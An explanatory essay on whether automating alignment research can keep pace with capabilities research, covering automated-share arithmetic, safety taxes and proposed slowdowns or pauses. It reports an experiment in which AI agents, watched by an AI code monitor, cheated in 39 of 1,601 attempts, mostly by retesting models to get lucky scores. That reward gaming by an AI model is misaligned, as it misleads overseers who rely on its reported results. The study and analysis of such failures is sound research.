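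We can infer little about f from an intervention rate unless we know how long each intervention takes. Suppose people step in on half of all six-hour tasks. If they spend 20 minutes each time, AI does about 97% of the hours, and with σ at 0 this work could go up to 36 times as fast. If they spend three hours each time, AI does 75% of the hours, and the work could go at most four times as fast. The reported rate also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out the time people spend redoing work that an agent got wrong.

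OpenAI plans to follow the intern with an automated researcher by March 2028. According to The Indian Express, the company wants that system to advance alignment as well as deep learning.

### Automated researchers on known alignment failures

The ten known alignment failures discussed earlier come from an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce each one. The failures were flattering users, lying under pressure, seeking power, gaming a measure of success, hiding uncertainty, obeying instructions planted in a document, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, violating privacy, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request).

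For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could read each other's results and code before trying again. Another AI monitored the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data or copying answers from a stronger model.

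The score on each benchmark was the *closed fraction*, the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

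Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark per failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this held-out test for all ten failures. Some of these tests were much stricter than others. For planted instructions, the method had to work when the model was using tools, a setting absent from the agents' own benchmarks. For power seeking, the held-out test was a set of new games from a benchmark the agents were already using. An AI auditor then invented new scenarios and tried to provoke each failure over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the originals in this test on almost every failure.

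The improvements probably made the models worse in other ways. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were too small to detect moderate losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

### Why the human comparison is indirect

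For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

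The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long, at roughly $4 an hour each, costs about $130 before paying for chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's day.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks. A method can score zero because of one neglected benchmark, and a researcher who saw that result might have fixed the method on a second attempt.

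The agents also made many more attempts, trying about 150 methods per failure while the researchers contributed about four ideas. Even if the quality of all these methods followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one. Part of that advantage is real, because trying more methods turns up better ones, but part is luck in noisy scoring. Chen and colleagues also point out that the 28 participants may not have been the strongest researchers.

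In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the human ideas made no difference to the scores. Agents might therefore be able to choose a research direction themselves for problems like these. But all the agents had read the published literature, most of which people wrote, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

### What part of alignment research this covers

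The experiment covers what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research. Once people had chosen a failure, the agents did almost everything, including the literature review, the ideas, the code and the write-up. People chose which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues propose dividing future work in a similar way, with people also refining the methods that agents find.

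Nobody has measured what share of alignment research this kind of work makes up. If it takes 20% of the hours and AI does 90% of it, f is 18% for the whole field. Unlimited AI labour would then speed up alignment research by a factor of at most 1.2 if σ is 0, or 1.5 if σ is 0.5, however good the agents' methods were.

The automated share of alignment research could be hard to increase. Agents have no benchmark to improve against when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built one. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test would take days too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

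They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent retested the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Agents did worse on research with no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that found the alignment methods. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

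Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and they were general AI research rather than a sample of alignment work. But they show how AI can automate a large share of a project without producing a usable result. If engineering had taken 70% of the hours on a project like these, AI would have automated 70% of it by the definition of f, but the people who had to find out what was wrong might have saved very little time.

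### Measuring the two fields side by side

Chan and colleagues propose comparing safety research with capabilities research by testing AI on research tasks, surveying staff, or running randomised trials of people working with and without AI.

The alignment experiment already provides half of the first comparison. For the other half, experimenters would give the same agents the same chips and 48 hours to improve ten measures of capability, and pay 28 capabilities researchers for ideas. This would fairly test the scorable part of each field, but it would leave out research without clear scores, where alignment is most likely to lag.

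Surveys have the weaknesses that METR found, but these matter less when comparing two groups than when estimating absolute gains. If safety and capabilities staff both exaggerate their gains fivefold, the ratio between their answers is still correct. The ratio is wrong only if one group exaggerates more, which could happen if, for example, errors in safety research take longer to notice than errors in code.

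A company could remove much of the guesswork with a randomised trial. It would randomly assign tasks from both fields to be done with or without AI, then compare how long they take and how good the results are. Quality would be harder to judge for the alignment tasks, and the trial would measure the speed-up on particular tasks rather than f. Estimating f would also require data on how researchers in each field divide their hours. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations build time-tracking software for this, though mainly to measure oversight and the overall extent of automation.

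Companies may not want to publish any of these results, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. They list the best candidates for such reporting as how companies divide their computing power, the share of spending that goes to capital, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI subverts its instructions. Their list does not include the tests, surveys and trials that would compare safety with capabilities.

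## Can more AI labour or slower capabilities work make up for a low share?

A company whose alignment research is less automated than its capabilities research can try to make up for the difference without automating more alignment research. It can move AI labour from capabilities research to alignment, hire alignment researchers, or slow its capabilities research.

### When extra AI labour stops helping

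Suppose AI can do 90% of alignment research and σ is 0, so every result needs a fixed amount of human work. While AI labour is scarce, people do some of the automatable tasks too, and research input is the sum of human and AI labour.

| AI labour, relative to human staff | Research input, relative to the staff alone | Staff time on tasks only people can do | AI labour left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
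| 3 times | 4 | 40% | 0% |
| 9 times | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 times | 10 | 100% | 91% |

AI labour helps until the staff spend all their time on tasks that only they can do. After that, the company needs more people or more automation. If AI does nine tenths of the work, each new researcher adds as much as ten did before automation. Raising the automated share, f, from 90% to 92% helps as much as hiring 25% more people. The limit is higher if σ is 0.5. In that case, AI labour worth 100 times the staff raises research input 55-fold.

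Below the limit, moving AI labour to alignment takes little away from capabilities research, because alignment is a small field. Suppose a company has 950 capabilities researchers, 50 alignment researchers and AI labour equal to another 5,000, which it divides in proportion to staff. Each field then has six times the input of its human researchers alone. Moving 200 units of AI labour from capabilities to alignment raises alignment's multiple from six to ten and reduces capabilities research's input by only 3.5%. Moving the other 4,550 units would stop most capabilities research without producing any more alignment research, because alignment would already be at its limit.

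The company could also move computing power from serving customers to safety work. In a scenario by Gan, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months, and the company does most of the extra safety work early, so that the work protects against more of what follows. But Gan's model has no human researchers, so the company can always put the extra computing power to good use.

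### Would companies move the labour?

*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* argues that they probably would not. AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. The post predicts that they will divide AI labour the same way, because the leading company will always have a rival a few months behind. It argues that a company that says its priorities will change once its models are nearly dangerous should prove it by putting safety first now.

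In Anthropic's sample week, however, safety work's share of the computing power for AI-driven research was twice its share of total computing power. This is limited evidence from one week at one company, and the share was still small.

Even a small share might be enough if it stays constant, because the AI labour it pays for improves. In the growth model, a constant share is enough if q, the growth that alignment input needs relative to capabilities input, is at most 1. The table shows the share of research resources that alignment needs if that share starts at 5%, human tasks never become the limit, and AI raises the value of a dollar equally in both fields.

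| q | Share needed after capabilities input grows 10-fold | After 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 34% |
| 2 | 34% | 84% |

A dollar may not buy equal progress in both fields. Supporters of the constant share point out that safety research is currently more short of labour than of computing power, and that much of it can be done as pure theory. If so, AI labour would help alignment more than capabilities, and a constant 5% could be enough even with q somewhat above 1. However, theory is also the part of alignment that is hardest for people to check.

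### The safety tax

*Safety tax functions*, an essay on dangerous technologies in general, calls the ratio of safety investment to capabilities investment the *safety tax*. Some problems have a lasting solution that takes few resources to apply, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals, so their safety tax eventually falls. Computer security needs continual investment because new systems give attackers new ways in.

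The tax also depends on which research AI automates first. Suppose AI makes each dollar buy ten times as much capabilities research but only 2.5 times as much alignment research. With q at 1, the tax must quadruple, which raises alignment's share of research resources from 5% to 17%. If the two multipliers are swapped, the share can fall to 1.3%.

The essay predicts that the tax will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, since they would struggle to build an independent power base or a leading AI laboratory of their own. Strongly superintelligent systems could easily cause one, but by then researchers would have had a lot of practice aligning dangerous systems, and AI could automate whichever fields people chose. Between these stages, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and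 still poor at others. It could in principle get good at alignment research first, but capabilities research has clearer measures of success and probably needs less philosophical judgement.

The decline after the peak is the more doubtful part, because it assumes that alignment has succeeded at every earlier stage and that AI eventually becomes good at questions without clear answers. One sceptic gives only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence would be competent enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe, unless its developers made a special effort. That estimate already assumes that the AI tries to do what its developers want.

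The height of the peak probably matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be fairly easy to meet, whereas spending 1,000 times as much on safety as on capabilities would take exceptional coordination. A sudden peak is also harder to meet than a gradual one, especially if human work is the limit, because a company can reassign its chips in a day but can't train new alignment researchers that quickly.

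Some researchers hope to lower the peak by improving the AI skills that alignment needs most, such as reasoning about questions that no experiment can settle. Critics reply that a lack of these skills also holds back capabilities research, so improving them could raise f in both fields and bring dangerous systems sooner. They also suspect that trust in the AI, rather than its skill, will limit how much alignment research people can hand over to it.

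### Does automation lock in an existing lag?

Another pessimistic argument compares when the two fields will reach their goals. For capabilities research, the goal is being able to build a system capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and for alignment research, it is being able to align that system. If alignment is behind when AI takes over most research, and both fields then speed up equally, alignment stays behind. It can overtake capabilities only if it gains more from automation.

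The later automation begins, the more it must speed up alignment research to keep pace with capabilities. Suppose that at the human pace, capabilities research would take eight more years to finish and alignment research would take ten. The last column assumes that progress is proportional to research input, σ is 0 and AI labour is unlimited.

| Automation begins after | Capabilities work left | Alignment work left | Extra speed-up alignment needs | Share needed if capabilities research goes 10 times as fast |
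|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1.25 times | 92% |
| 4 years | 4 years | 6 years | 1.5 times | 93% |
| 6 years | 2 years | 4 years | 2 times | 95% |
| 7 years | 1 year | 3 years | 3 times | 97% |

The researcher who made this argument listed three ways it could fail, and doubted all of them.

- AI might help capabilities research less, because that research relies on ever more hardware while alignment relies on ideas. But the reliance on hardware may exist only because careful engineering is expensive. If AI made engineering cheap, companies could get much more out of the chips they have.
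- Companies might give most of their automated research to alignment. But if they were inclined to, they would probably be doing more alignment research already. Developers with most of the world's automated research capacity would also have to agree, and any that did would fall behind in capabilities.
- Alignment might turn out to be easy. But people tend to underestimate problems of this kind, and the record of computer security, one of the few similar problems, is not encouraging.

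The reply about companies' priorities looks weaker now that the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly supported slowing down, though supporting a slowdown is not the same as reassigning most of their AI labour. The argument also assumes that alignment is behind, which nobody can measure, and its author did not claim much confidence in it.

### What slowing capabilities research buys

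When σ is 0, alignment research must be 90% automated to match tenfold growth in capabilities input (M), but only 75% automated to match fourfold growth. Slowing capabilities research therefore reduces the share that must be automated. It also gives alignment staff more time, so it helps even when the tasks left to humans limit progress, whereas extra AI labour does not.

A large cut in M requires a large cut in the computing power used for capabilities research. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so halving capabilities research's share slows that research by only 29%. If research input responds in the same way, cutting M from 10 to 4 means reducing capabilities research's share of the company's computing power from 50% to 8%.

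The lower requirement is also temporary. If capabilities input grows 2.4-fold a year, M goes from 4 to 10 in just under 13 months. An alignment field that is 75% automated and halves its human-only share every year takes 16 months to reach 90%, so it would need a delay of just over three months. If its automated share stopped rising, any delay would only postpone the shortfall.

Two essays by Anthropic's chief executive propose slowing capabilities work for this purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. He finds one form of limit promising, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a significantly more capable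 new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Alignment researchers could apparently use the new model immediately, so the rule would help alignment more than capabilities work, as it must for alignment to catch up. The rule would also require someone to decide which research counts as alignment.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long such measures would delay AI progress. The waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day version, which Anthropic has committed to try, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks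 this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the one for the longer wait is generous because it assumes the policy starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

### How much alignment work a pause could buy

A developer with a lead could stop advancing capabilities when they became dangerous and put all its AI labour into alignment until its rivals caught up. In 2023 a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy estimated how much alignment work this would allow. He imagined a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time. Running on the same chips afterwards, it could produce about 20 million tokens a second. He assumed 100 tokens of output were worth one second of a human researcher's work. On these assumptions, each month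 of lead would provide as much work as 15,000 researchers do in 15 months.

The number of researchers should be about 40,000, because the calculation includes round-the-clock work in the AI's speed but not in the total. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the figure of 100 tokens per second of research, which he more or less made up. If a second of research took 1,000 tokens, the pause would yield a tenth as much research. With a model trained on 1,000 times the computing power in four months, it would yield 100 times as much.

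These figures all measure AI labour, however. A pause would yield much less research if people still had to do part of it. With f at 90% and σ at 0, an alignment staff of 100 could do 1,000 researcher-months of work in each month of the pause, using under 0.5% of the AI labour available. With σ at 0.5, they could do almost 10,000. The original estimate also comes with the caveats that human supervision could drastically reduce the benefit and that a rival who stole the model would eliminate the lead at once.

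A pause also lets hardware accumulate. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. After pausing for a year, a company could do the capabilities research it had originally planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If the company put everything it could spare into safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years' service. These figures assume that safety research is productive enough for the plan to work at all.

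### The case against slowing

A developer that slows alone reduces only its own M. Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and partly because AI could bring benefits. Lifland, by contrast, concludes from such a short lead that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed receptive to Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered it with "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

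Slowing capabilities work too early may achieve little. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about later risks from models that couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against absolute pauses because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful, and favours limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives.

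Capabilities progress might also rebound after a pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a laboratory that paused larger training runs would later end up somewhere between resuming at its old rate and catching up to where it would have been. If the laboratory recovered half the lost ground, a 12-month pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only six months.

Finally, slowing capabilities work prolongs exposure to existing models. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, which doesn't depend on how long the step takes, from the danger of running the current one, which accumulates every month. An extra month therefore lowers total risk only if the safety research done in that month removes more danger than the current models add.
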